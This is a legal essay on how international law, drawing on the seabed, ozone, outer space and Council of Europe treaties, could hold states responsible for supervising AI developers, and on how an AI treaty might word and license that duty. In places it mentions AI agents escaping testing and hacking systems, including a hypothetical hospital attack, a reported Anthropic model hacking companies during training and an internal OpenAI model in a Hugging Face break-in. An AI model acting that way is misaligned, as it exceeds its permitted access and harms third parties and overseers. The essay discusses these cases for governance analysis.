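The closest legal model for AI developers comes from deep-sea mining. Under the law of the sea, a private company can mine the international seabed only if a state sponsors it and the International Seabed Authority gives it a contract. Nauru, a Pacific island with about ten thousand inhabitants, had sponsored a company and worried what it would owe if the company did serious damage. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a part of ITLOS, what sponsoring states have to do and when they have to pay. The Chamber answered in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

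The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives sponsoring states the responsibility "to ensure" that their contractors comply with the mining rules. The Chamber explained that the Convention needs this duty because it does not bind contractors directly, so each state must use its power over its own companies to make the rules effective for them.

The Chamber held that a sponsoring state's duty to "ensure" compliance is an obligation of conduct, and more specifically one of due diligence. The state must use adequate means and do its utmost to secure compliance, but it does not breach its duty every time a contractor breaks a rule. A treaty drafter could easily assume otherwise, because in ordinary English to ensure a result is to guarantee it.

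The Chamber's main reason was that treaties use "ensure" to avoid two unattractive positions. Making a state liable for every violation by every person under its jurisdiction would be unreasonable, and saying only that private conduct is not attributable to the state would be unsatisfactory. The other official languages supported this reading, since the French *veiller à* and the Spanish *velar* suggest watching over something more than guaranteeing it.

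Suppose an AI treaty required each party to ensure that developers test models before deployment. If a developer skipped a test and fooled a competent inspector with forged results, the skipped test would not by itself put the home state in breach. If the state had no inspectors, however, it could be in breach for failing to supervise the developer.

#### A standard that moves

The Chamber declined to define due diligence precisely, because its requirements change with knowledge and risk. Looking for minerals is generally less risky than exploring a deposit, and exploring is less risky than extracting it, so the state must be strictest about extraction. The level of care may also depend on the mineral. The state must keep its national rules under review, because rules that were adequate when adopted may not stay adequate.

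Due diligence includes precaution. A state fails in this duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. The ICJ endorsed this passage in 2025.

Applied to AI, the standard would require little oversight of a company that fine-tunes a small translation model and strict oversight of one that trains agents with access to the live internet. It would also rise with each generation of models, so a regulator that wrote good testing rules in 2024 and never revised them could fall below it.

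#### What the state must actually do

The sponsoring state chooses its measures, but the Convention requires them to include laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. The Chamber took this standard to rule out arbitrary measures and to require good faith. The measures should be in force for the length of the contractor's contract and may include active supervision. They must also make the contractor's obligations enforceable.

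A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough. Other states could not invoke it against the sponsoring state, and it might be secret, which would make it hard to check whether the state had met its obligations. The Chamber relied partly on the Convention's wording, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to AI. Its reasons do seem to fit AI, though, because a government may prefer a voluntary testing agreement with a developer to a statute. Such an agreement could give the government excellent access to models but leave a committee with little to examine.

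Besides the duty to ensure compliance, sponsoring states have what the Chamber called direct obligations. It listed six of the most important:

- assisting the Authority in its control of mining
- applying a precautionary approach
- applying best environmental practices
- making sure that guarantees exist in case the Authority issues an emergency order
- making compensation available through the national courts for pollution damage
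- conducting environmental impact assessments

A state can escape liability for damage caused by a contractor if it shows that it took all necessary and appropriate measures to secure compliance. It cannot use this defence if it breaks a direct obligation of its own. For example, a state that never opened its courts to pollution victims cannot defend that failure by pointing to the quality of its mining code.

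The two kinds of duty overlap. The Chamber noted that most of the direct obligations take the form of duties to ensure compliance with a specific rule, and that performing them counts as evidence of due diligence. An AI treaty could still impose direct obligations for tasks that the government performs itself, such as reporting serious incidents to other parties or keeping its courts open to foreign victims. This would avoid much of the argument about whether the state had tried hard enough.

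The 2011 and 2025 opinions differ on how much a state's capabilities affect its duty of due diligence. The Chamber held that the general duty applies equally to rich and poor sponsoring states, partly to stop companies from seeking out states with weak regulation. It allowed for differences only in some direct obligations, such as precaution. The ICJ made a state's capabilities a key factor in due diligence generally, and accepted that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. The opinions do not strictly conflict, because the Chamber was interpreting one treaty and the ICJ mostly customary law, but anyone drafting an AI agreement will have to choose between the two approaches. The United States and China would have to meet a demanding standard under either.

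#### Damage that nobody pays for

A sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed in its own duty, damage occurred, and the failure caused the damage. The claimant must prove the causal link. Several governments wanted the sponsoring state to pay for any damage the contractor could not cover, and others opposed this. The Chamber found that the Convention does not allow such residual liability, and it also rejected liability without fault.

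Suppose a contractor does $500 million of damage and goes bankrupt after paying $120 million, leaving the victims $380 million short. They can claim the rest from the sponsoring state only if its carelessness caused the loss. A diligent state owes them nothing, and a careless one owes them nothing for the damage if the accident would have happened anyway. The Chamber held that customary law does not fill this gap in liability either, and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

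The result follows from due diligence, but it is hard on the victims, who had no say in the state's supervision or the company's finances. The same would happen under an AI treaty modelled on the seabed rules. The largest developers could pay for ordinary damage, but perhaps not for the kind of disaster that leads people to want a treaty. The treaty itself would have to require insurance or set up a fund, because a duty to ensure compliance does not include either.

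### Six questions for a committee

A compliance committee will not usually decide whether a state is responsible for failing to prevent a company's conduct. The International Court of Justice held in 2025 that the Paris Agreement's committee lacks the capacity to decide state responsibility because it cannot settle disputes or order remedies. But a committee can ask whether a party made the efforts the treaty required, and it can draw its questions from the court decisions.

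Suppose an agent that a company is still testing gets out onto the internet and disables a foreign hospital's booking system. The model has not been released, and no official knew about the test. The committee might ask the company's home state six questions.

1. Was the risk foreseeable? The committee should fix a date and collect what was public by then, along with the company's own test results and risk assessments. Van Benthem's post on EJIL: Talk! is useful here because the incidents it lists have dates. By early October 2026 they were public, including an Anthropic model's hacking of three companies during training. After that, a government could hardly plead that an escape during testing took it by surprise. For an escape in early 2025 the plea would be more respectable, though not conclusive, since plausible indications are enough to trigger precaution. The government need not have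 foreseen this hospital or this method of attack. Foreseeing that kind of accident is sufficient.

2. What did the state know, and what could it have learned? Incident reports, briefing notes and correspondence with the company show actual knowledge. To judge what the state could have learned, the committee would look at its legal power to demand documents, the number of officials able to understand them, and the requests they made. The ICJ requires states to seek out the information they need to assess a risk, so "the company never told us" is a weak answer from a ministry that never asked. If a government refuses to hand over its records, the committee could draw cautious inferences in the manner of *Corfu Channel*, at least if its rules allow that.

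3. What rules and powers did the state have? The evidence is the legislation in force on the day of the escape, together with any regulations and the agency's mandate. The committee should check whether the rules covered testing inside the company. Laws that apply only when a developer puts a model on the market would have missed this case. It should also check whether officials could have stopped a test, or only fined the company afterwards.

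4. Did the state use its powers? A committee would want inspection records, orders, penalties, budgets and vacancies. If the developer had filed 40 reports of containment problems in a year and the agency had followed up three, those numbers would tell the committee more than the statute. A clean record of enforcement is ambiguous, because an agency that has never issued an order may have well-behaved companies or may not be looking.

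5. Did the state's rules meet recognised standards? The ICJ accepts that standards can come from non-binding texts and from recommended technical practice. For AI these are still thin. The September 2026 Call for Control is some evidence of the testing that its signatories consider reasonable, and weaker evidence against governments that stayed out. The committee could also compare the rules of other home states and the safety practices that leading developers have published. A practice that every serious developer follows voluntarily is a modest thing for a government to require.

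6. Did the state act once it had a warning? Here the committee needs a timeline: when officials first heard of the escape, when they contacted the company, when they ordered it to shut the agent down, and when they told the hospital's government. In *Tehran Hostages* the ICJ stressed that the Iranian authorities knew that action was urgent, had the means to act, and did not use them. Albania's silence about the mines shows why the warning to the other state should be on the list. For an agent that copies itself or keeps attacking, a delay of two days may be worse than a month's delay over a leaking pipe.

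The answers do not add up to a score. A government that does well on all six has met an obligation of conduct, even though the hospital lost its booking system. Excellent crisis management does not make up for having no power to inspect developers, although the committee may recommend different help for such a government. If the company deceived a capable inspectorate, the committee should say so in its report, because other parties will otherwise assume the government was negligent.

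### Do states already have to regulate AI?

All six questions presuppose a duty. A treaty would supply one, but some lawyers think that general international law already does.

In the most ambitious version of the argument, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, three legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, contend that states must already take regulatory action against the possibility that AI will cause human extinction. Their premise is that experts generally accept that the probability is above zero, though they disagree about how high it is. The scholars do not argue that extinction is likely. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers who responded thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

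Druzin and colleagues base their legal argument on the precautionary principle and the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law that began in environmental law and now covers any existential risk. Human rights law requires governments to protect people's lives as well as to refrain from killing them. They argue that this obligation, combined with the precautionary principle, creates a positive duty to regulate AI. They criticise existing measures, including the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, for not confronting the risk of extinction.

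The precautionary step seems to be the weaker of the two. In 2011 the ITLOS Chamber saw only a "trend" towards making the precautionary approach customary law, and noted that the standard formulation, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, concerns cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. In 2025 the ICJ used precaution to determine how much care an existing duty requires. Neither body treated it as an independent source of duties in other fields. Precaution explains why a state that already has a duty to prevent a certain harm cannot wait for proof, but the source of that duty still has to be shown.

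The right to life is a better basis for holding a state responsible. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in 2018 that states should regulate companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people abroad. But the Committee's interpretations are not binding, and the United States has long rejected the view that the Covenant applies broadly beyond its borders. China has signed but not ratified the Covenant. The argument is therefore weakest for the two countries where the leading developers are based. It is easier to make on behalf of people inside the home state, whom an extinction-level accident would also kill.

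Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer under President Obama, and Beatrice Walton start instead from the warnings that technology executives have given about their own products. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026), they argue that these warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. One can accept that without accepting that a duty already exists, and doubts about the present law are a good reason to want new law. The warnings also matter under the present law, because once the head of a company has told the public that its technology could be catastrophic, the company's home state will struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

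#### Is the duty too vague to apply?

Critics can cite the Chamber, which conceded that the content of due diligence is hard to describe precisely, and the ICJ, which said that applying it may be complex. A government might reasonably complain that it will learn what the duty required only after an accident.

The ICJ answered the objection that the standard is vague by saying that decision-makers should apply it objectively, using the elements the Court had listed. National courts have also long judged people by standards such as reasonable care. The ICJ's answer works well for climate change, where the Court could rely on the reports of the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, as authoritative statements of the science. AI has no body of comparable standing. The International AI Safety Report surveys the research, but governments do not approve its summary line by line, as they do the IPCC's. Until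 a comparable body exists, the vagueness objection is serious in borderline cases. It is weak when a government has no rules at all or has ignored a specific warning.

#### States that deny a duty for cyber operations

State practice raises a more serious objection. Much of the harm AI agents have done so far looks like hacking, and several governments deny that customary law imposes a general duty of due diligence for cyber operations. The United States said in 2021 that it had not identified the state practice and legal conviction needed to support such a duty. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have expressed similar doubts. Britain argues that states agreed at the UN only to a voluntary norm against knowingly letting others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, which suggests they did not think a binding rule existed.

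France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands take the opposite view. They can argue that *Corfu Channel* stated a duty of every state and made no exception for technologies that did not exist in 1949. The Oxford Process, a group of lawyers that includes Koh, has published statements on how international law protects hospitals, elections and infrastructure from cyber operations, each with more than 100 signatories. Koh described the group as a grassroots response to stalled official discussions. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* reports that the group also plans to address AI. The group's statement on health care supports a duty to take feasible measures, but expert statements cannot replace state practice.

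*From Compute to Coercion*, a proposal for making the suppliers of computing power part of AI oversight, avoids the dispute by invoking state due diligence only "where applicable". That caution is sensible, because a committee would be unwise to base a finding against the United States on a customary rule that the country has openly rejected. But if the United States had ratified a treaty with an explicit duty to supervise developers, its views on customary law in cyberspace would not affect that duty.

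#### Can governments see inside the laboratories?

Governments also object that they lack the information they need to supervise AI developers. Developers keep their training methods secret, and officials rarely understand the systems as well as the engineers do.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that states can constrain frontier development in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A government can also get information from sources other than the developer. *From Compute to Coercion* points out that companies that rent out computing power can identify their customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access. The state could require these companies to report defined high-risk activity and suspend particular customers. This would help less with a developer that owns its data centres, and records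 of how much computing power a customer used do not show what the resulting model can do.

The objection also carries less legal weight than governments might hope. A legislature can remove many of the obstacles by giving an agency access to laboratories and the money to hire engineers. The ICJ meant its allowance for limited capacity to apply to countries that lack resources, so the United States and China could not credibly rely on it. The Court added that limited means cannot justify undue delay.

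The objection is strongest where the developer is also ignorant, because a state cannot use its inspection powers to get a fact about a model that the company itself has not discovered. The committee would then have to ask whether the state had required tests that might have revealed the fact, and whether anyone at the time knew how to perform them.

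## Four ways to word a state's duty over a company

Under a due diligence rule, a committee may need months to decide how hard a government tried. The drafters of an AI agreement can shorten or avoid that argument by how they word the state's duty over the company. Existing treaties provide four models. A party can promise a result for the whole country, promise to ensure that its companies comply, accept responsibility for private activity as if the activity were its own, or promise only to adopt laws and other measures.

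### A result for the whole country

The Montreal Protocol limits national totals. Under Article 2, in the text on EUR-Lex, "Each Party shall ensure" that its "calculated level" of a group of chemicals stays within a limit in every twelve-month period. The seabed rules also use "ensure", but for a sponsoring state's duty of effort concerning another person's behaviour. Because the Protocol's duty concerns a party's own national figure, it is an obligation of result, which a party breaches if it exceeds the limit, however hard it tried to comply.

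Under the definitions in Article 1 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, production is the amount a country makes, minus the amount it destroys with approved technology and the amount it uses up entirely as feedstock for other chemicals. Recycled material does not count. The official method of calculation, in UNEP's *Article 3*, comes to two formulas for each group of substances:

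calculated production = the sum, over all substances in the group, of w × (m − d − f)

calculated consumption = calculated production + calculated imports − calculated exports

Here m is the number of tonnes made in a year, d the tonnes destroyed and f the tonnes used as feedstock. The weight w is the substance's ozone-depleting potential, meaning the damage one tonne does compared with a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. (For hydrofluorocarbons, which the parties added in 2016, the weight is the gas's warming effect.)

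Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and destroys 10 of them. It also makes 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, and uses 20 of them as feedstock. Its calculated production is 1.0 × 90 + 0.8 × 30 = 114. If it imports 10 tonnes of CFC-11 and exports 30 tonnes of CFC-113 to other parties, its calculated consumption is 114 + 10 − 24 = 100.

Neither formula mentions companies, so a committee can find a shortfall without naming a factory. Drafters of an AI treaty could not just copy this arithmetic, though. If a treaty capped a country's training at 10²⁷ operations a year and its developers used 5×10²⁶ on approved work, a secret run of 3×10²⁶ would bring the total to 8×10²⁶, still under the cap. To catch a forbidden run, drafters would have to base the formula on the number of unapproved runs and set the limit at zero.

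### A duty to ensure that companies comply

The seabed model would read something like "Each Party shall ensure that developers under its jurisdiction do not conduct unapproved training runs." Under the Seabed Disputes Chamber's interpretation, this is a duty of due diligence.

Drafters often choose between similar verbs without much thought, but the choice matters. "Prevent" sounds like a guarantee, although courts have usually read duties to prevent harm as duties of effort. "Not permit" is arguably weaker than "ensure", because a government that knew nothing about a training run can say it did not permit it. Drafters who want a guarantee should add words such as "regardless of the care the Party has taken". Otherwise a government's lawyers will cite the 2011 seabed opinion to argue that the duty requires only effort, and they will probably succeed.

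### Private activity as national activity

Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether government agencies or "non-governmental entities" carry them out. The article also requires private activities to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Outer Space Liability for Damages*.

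In *The Origins of Authorisation* (2011), von der Dunk traces the rule to a dispute between the superpowers in the 1950s and 1960s. The Soviet Union opposed any private activity in space, while the United States wanted to allow it. By 1962 the telephone company AT&T already owned a satellite. The compromise let companies into space on condition that states took responsibility for them.

Lawyers disagree about how far Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states answer for private companies. *Responsibility in Space Law*, a note from the International Institute of Space Law, divides the article into three duties: to ensure that national activities conform to the treaty, to authorise and supervise private ones, and to bear responsibility for activities in space. It treats the acts of non-governmental entities as attributable to the state. That is a common reading, but some lawyers think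 the state answers only for failing to assure conformity, which would make the article close to a duty to ensure. An AI treaty could settle the point by providing that a private developer's conduct "shall be considered the conduct of the Party".

In January 2018, Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, had four tiny satellites launched from India after the US Federal Communications Commission had refused permission because they might be too small to track. The commission later settled with the company for $900,000. If Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty attributes private conduct to the state, the United States carried out an activity that its own regulator had forbidden. It was not necessarily in breach, since the treaty does not prohibit small satellites, and no other government appears to have brought a claim. Under an AI treaty that attributed private conduct in the same way and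 banned unapproved training runs, a state would be in breach if a company carried out a run that the state's own regulator had refused to approve.

### A duty to adopt measures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. A party may either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It announces its choice in a declaration, which it can change later.

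The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that the European Union filed its declaration on private actors when it ratified in May 2026. Ukraine's entry in the same database records that it declared, on signing a year earlier, that it would take other appropriate measures. A reviewer can test little in such a declaration, because "appropriate measures" could mean a licensing statute with inspectors or guidance on a ministry's website.

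The convention would probably not cover a secret training run anyway, because it largely exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, the legal scholars Villalobos and Maas count the exceptions for private actors and for activities before deployment among the convention's significant gaps.

The convention is not yet in force either. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026), including every member of the G7, but in mid-2026 the Council of Europe still listed only one ratification, the EU's. According to the Council of Europe, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from its member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five.

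### One secret training run under all four wordings

Suppose a treaty forbids unapproved training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and a licensed company secretly completes a run of 3×10²⁶ operations. The run would take about 88 days on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their peak speed.

The home state could be careful or careless under the same licensing law. The careful state employs engineers who read the monthly usage reports from data centres and make surprise inspections. The company fools them by labelling the chips as busy with customers' requests and forging the logs to match. By the time the engineers notice an inconsistency, the run is over, and the government tells the other parties within days. The careless state collects the same reports, but nobody reads them. In the second week an employee writes to the ministry about the run, and no one replies, although more than 70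 days remain to stop it.

| Wording | What the committee must establish | Careful state | Careless state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the whole country | An unapproved run above the limit took place within the party's jurisdiction | Shortfall | Shortfall |
| Duty to ensure | The run, and the party's failure to take adequate precautions | No shortfall | Shortfall |
| Private activity as national activity | The run, and a link that makes it the party's national activity | Shortfall, as if a ministry had made the run | The same, plus a failure to supervise |
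| Duty to adopt measures | The party lacks the laws or measures that the treaty requires | No shortfall | Probably no shortfall |

If the treaty requires a national result, the careful government and the careless one get the same finding. The difference between them matters only when the parties choose a response, which might be technical help for the careful state and a caution for the careless one. A dispute under this wording would probably concern measurement, because a company can use number formats of different precision and count its operations in more than one way.

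Under a duty to ensure, the committee would ask the due diligence questions about foresight, knowledge, powers and enforcement. The size of the run would count against both governments at first, since 100,000 chips working for three months are hard to overlook. The careful state could answer that it knew about the chips but the company had lied about their use. If the committee accepted that, it would record that a company had broken the law, that a forbidden model existed, and that no party was in default.

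Treating a company's training run as national activity is the harshest wording for a careful state. If the treaty attributes the company's conduct to the state for every purpose, and the company deceives the government with forged logs, those logs may count as the government's own false reports. A drafter could avoid this by attributing only the training run. An attribution clause can also extend every rule in the treaty to private companies at once, whereas a national-result clause covers only what its own text counts.

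Even the careless state may satisfy a duty to adopt measures, because it has a licensing law, which is what the treaty required. The run is at most evidence that the law does not work. The committee could cite the International Court of Justice's 2025 view that a policy adopted as a formality does not satisfy a duty of this kind. That would help the committee if the statute gave nobody the power to inspect, but less so if the statute was sound and officials did not read their inbox, unless the treaty also required parties to enforce their laws.

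### Where the published AI proposals stand

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants to halt work towards superintelligence, published one of the most detailed draft agreements in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The invented run is 300 times that size. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

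The draft words the state's duty differently in different articles. Under Article I each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its jurisdiction, which looks like a duty to achieve a national result. Article II adds a presumption that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a committee would not have to prove the company's intent. But under Article IV, which deals with training itself, a party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, and a careful state could say that it permitted nothing. Article IV also requires a party that discovers a training run above the limits to report it, and to halt it if it is still under way, so the drafters evidently expected that a run might start without the government's knowledge.

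On balance, the training rule is closer to a duty to ensure than to a national result, but it is ambiguous. The ambiguity could be dangerous, because Scher and colleagues contemplate other parties disabling the chips of a state that persists in violating the agreement. A government should know beforehand whether one company's deception counts as a violation by the state.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, has the same "not permit" clause. Its drafters describe themselves as not well versed in international law, so the mixture of verbs may be less deliberate than a lawyer would assume. The draft spreads the power to judge more widely than the November 2025 agreement, whose council starts with just the United States and China. A conference of all the parties would consider compliance matters,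 and a 15-member council would approve inspections by majority vote.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty in which states "bear ultimate responsibility for enforcing provisions", including pauses in development. This sounds like the Outer Space Treaty, but it makes states responsible for enforcement, not for what companies do, so it amounts to a duty to ensure. The clause on pauses is stricter. If government AI safety institutes judge that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the parties should ensure that its development stops, and a committee could treat that as a result the state must achieve. The secret run would not trigger this clause, because no institute had seen the model. The committee would have to rely on the requirement to audit models above the threshold and ask how well the state had enforced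 it.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes institutions but does not draft a clause on responsibility. National regulators would require risk assessments and eventually approve frontier training runs in advance. An international agency would develop common safeguards and monitor firms and data centres, and only states that it found compliant could import the most advanced chips. Each state would mainly have to adopt and run a domestic system that meets the common standard. This is a duty to adopt measures, like the Council of Europe's version, but the monitoring and control over chip imports would give it more force. It is unclear whether a single secret training run would make the national system non-compliant. Belfield would allow sanctions on the laboratories and data centres responsible, according to their culpability, but does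 not specify how much of the blame the state would share.

Villalobos and Maas favour a framework convention, a treaty that begins with general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. Such general duties commonly require parties to take "measures" or develop policies, so much of the convention would be a duty to adopt measures. But Villalobos and Maas want a hybrid, with detailed obligations wherever states already agree, and suggest a prohibition on developing or deploying certain highly advanced systems. They leave open whether a company's violation of that prohibition would put its home state in breach, and any of the other three wordings could be used to settle that question.

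Villalobos and Maas also warn that governments may treat a general duty as the most they have to do, and that protocols can be slow. The Kyoto Protocol entered into force eleven years after the UN climate convention, though the Montreal Protocol did so only four months after its parent convention. Villalobos and Maas would therefore list the protocols in the convention and perhaps set deadlines for negotiating them.

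### Strictness, effort and ratification

Under a strict wording, a committee doesn't have to argue about effort, but careful governments can still have findings made against them. Suppose good supervision cuts the yearly chance of a secret run from 10% to 2%. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such run is still about 18% in a careful state, compared with about 65% in a careless one. If the treaty required a national result, nearly one careful government in five would have a finding against it by the end of the decade. A duty to ensure would spare those governments, provided the committee judged them correctly, but their neighbours would then face a forbidden model even though no party was in default.

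Ratification records do not show that states consistently prefer the softer duty, although a finance or trade ministry asked to guarantee a private laboratory's honesty probably would. The Outer Space Treaty entered into force within nine months of opening for signature and has more than 110 parties. Every UN member has ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Council of Europe's convention, which has the most permissive wording of the three on private companies, had one ratification after almost two years.

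That comparison does not prove that strict wording is harmless. In 1967 there was hardly any private activity in space, so the superpowers gave up little by accepting responsibility for it. The Montreal Protocol provided money for poorer countries and restricted trade with states that did not join. A government that accepted the same duty for AI would be responsible for some of the most valuable companies in the world. Still, the record suggests that what a state gains by joining matters at least as much as the verb used to state its duty, and that drafters who weaken the duty may get nothing in return.

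Strict wording can also discourage disclosure. A government that discovers and reports a secret training run supplies the evidence for a finding against itself, so it may prefer to deal with the company quietly. A rule that covers only what the state "permits" instead rewards a government for not looking. Self-reporting under the Montreal procedure reduces the disincentive to disclose under strict wording. An AI treaty could go further and rule out penalties for a party that had supervised the company properly and reported the run promptly.

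For very large runs, the best choice seems to be to base the finding on the national result and have the parties consider how careful the government was when they choose the response. A careful state would lose less from a committee's finding than from a court's judgment. The treaty should state that the finding does not prove a lack of due diligence, or governments will fight it as if it did. A separate duty to ensure would let the committee criticise careless supervision even in years when no forbidden run was discovered.

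A strict duty is harder to justify for smaller runs. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips could complete a run of 10²² operations in about a week, and no government can guarantee that nobody in the country has done so. Their draft makes a similar distinction for hardware. Each party "ensures" that clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100s are in declared facilities, but need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor whether people are assembling new clusters from loose chips.

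However, visible runs may not be the ones that matter most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The invented case's threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover such models, so a committee would have no breach to find under any of the four wordings. A fixed threshold also covers less as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient, the company in the invented case could build the same model with 10²⁶ operations, which would not exceed the threshold.

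This causes the most trouble for strict duties. A government will guarantee a result only if it knows exactly what it is guaranteeing, so drafters set a numerical threshold. A duty to ensure can work with a looser trigger, such as "models with dangerous capabilities", because the committee judges precautions and the standard of care rises with knowledge. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but concluded that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Their draft instead sets a low threshold and lets the head of its technical body change it immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China agree to keep it. Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the threshold and add other measures to it.

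Either method could leave a state strictly bound by a limit that it never ratified. The Montreal Protocol offers a precedent for that too. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the new limits bind every party, including those that voted against them.

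## Licensing AI developers to meet a treaty duty

A treaty can oblige a state to prevent unapproved training runs, but a company that starts one breaks no law unless national law forbids it. States usually fill this gap by requiring companies to get a licence from a national authority before acting, and the authority can revoke that licence. *BEEs in Space* (Wagner 2018) describes licensing as a common way to make international rules binding on companies that are not subjects of international law.

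Some treaties themselves require private operators to hold a licence. Under the Radio Regulations of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, no private person or enterprise may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government concerned. An AI treaty could use the same wording, with "training run above the limit" in place of "transmitting station". A compliance committee would then have to check only whether the run took place and whether the company had a licence for it.

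### The parts of a licence

Under a licensing law, a developer has to satisfy officials before starting a training run, whereas under a law that only bans dangerous runs, officials have to prove that a run is dangerous. An unlicensed run is illegal even if it turns out to be harmless. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses private satellites that use radio, can grant a licence only if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest, so doubt counts against the applicant.

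Licence conditions turn a general duty into specific instructions, such as keeping a model off the internet until it passes certain tests. Satellite licences often require operators to do what they described in their applications, according to the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities*, a presentation on a UN website. The television company DISH had promised to save enough fuel to move its EchoStar-7 satellite at least 300 km above its working orbit at the end of its life. The satellite reached only 122 km, and DISH paid a $150,000 penalty in 2023. Nobody can now control the satellite, and moving it is impracticable. An AI licence should therefore rely on conditions that officials can check during the training run.

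Reports give officials the information they need for those checks. A developer might have to report its computing use every month, its test results at fixed stages, and any serious incident within a day or two. Inspections let officials compare the reports with what is happening in the data centre.

The authority also needs the power to stop work. Without it, officials who discover a dangerous training run in its second week can only prepare a case against the company while the run continues. A stop order should take effect at once, with any appeal heard afterwards, and bind the data centre's operator as well as the developer. Finally, penalties include fines, loss of the licence, and refusal of the next one. Refusal may worry a company more than a fine.

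### When a developer should need permission

A licence could attach to a large purchase of computing power, to training, to use inside the company, or to release.

Purchases are the easiest to see, because few companies sell or rent advanced chips in bulk. But a purchase licence doesn't cover chips that a developer already owns. It also reveals little about what the buyer will do with new chips, which can be used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

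A training licence can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials have to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. If a licence were required only above a set number of computing operations, the requirement would miss efficiently trained models, and perhaps also further training that uses little compute but gives a finished model new abilities. Licensing in stages would help. Developers would need one permission to start training and another to continue after tests on the partly trained model.

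The best case for licensing internal use comes from the incidents of summer 2026. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points out that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in at Hugging Face. A licence required only for release would not have covered that model. The difficulty is deciding when internal use starts, because running a model to test it is already using it.

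Licensing at release gives officials a finished model to examine and a company eager for a decision. If the company intends to publish the model's weights, this is also the last useful moment to refuse a licence. But a release licence does not cover anything that happens earlier, including theft of the weights and accidents in testing.

Medicines regulators deal with a similar problem by requiring one permission for trials on people and another for sale. Under an equivalent system for an AI treaty concerned with loss of control, a company would need permission for the largest training runs, then a second permission before giving the model internet access or using it for the company's own research. A release licence could be enough for a treaty concerned only with misuse by customers.

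### Import and export licences under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol makes licensing a separate duty. Its *Article 4B* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat) requires each party to "establish and implement" a system for licensing imports and exports of the chemicals the Protocol controls. The duty covers used, recycled and reclaimed chemicals as well as new ones, which matters because a smuggler can label new refrigerant as recycled. The original deadline was January 2000 or three months after the article took effect for the party, whichever was later. Developing countries could take until 2002 or 2005 for some groups of chemicals. A similar rule for hydrofluorocarbons followed in 2019, with a possible delay to 2021.

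An importer who wants to bring in 20 tonnes of a refrigerant typically applies to a ministry, which can refuse if the year's national quota has run out. Customs officers then release the shipment only if the importer has a licence. The importer's duty comes entirely from national law, because Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol leaves the criteria, inspections and penalties to each party.

A party must report to the Secretariat within three months of introducing its licensing system. The Secretariat circulates a list of the parties that have reported and forwards the information to the Implementation Committee, so a missing system is easy to spot. By the time the parties adopted UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XX/14* in 2008, 159 parties to the amendment that introduced the rule had set up licensing systems. The list doesn't show whether customs officers inspect the containers, but the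 committee has a reason to ask because the rule requires parties to "implement" their systems.

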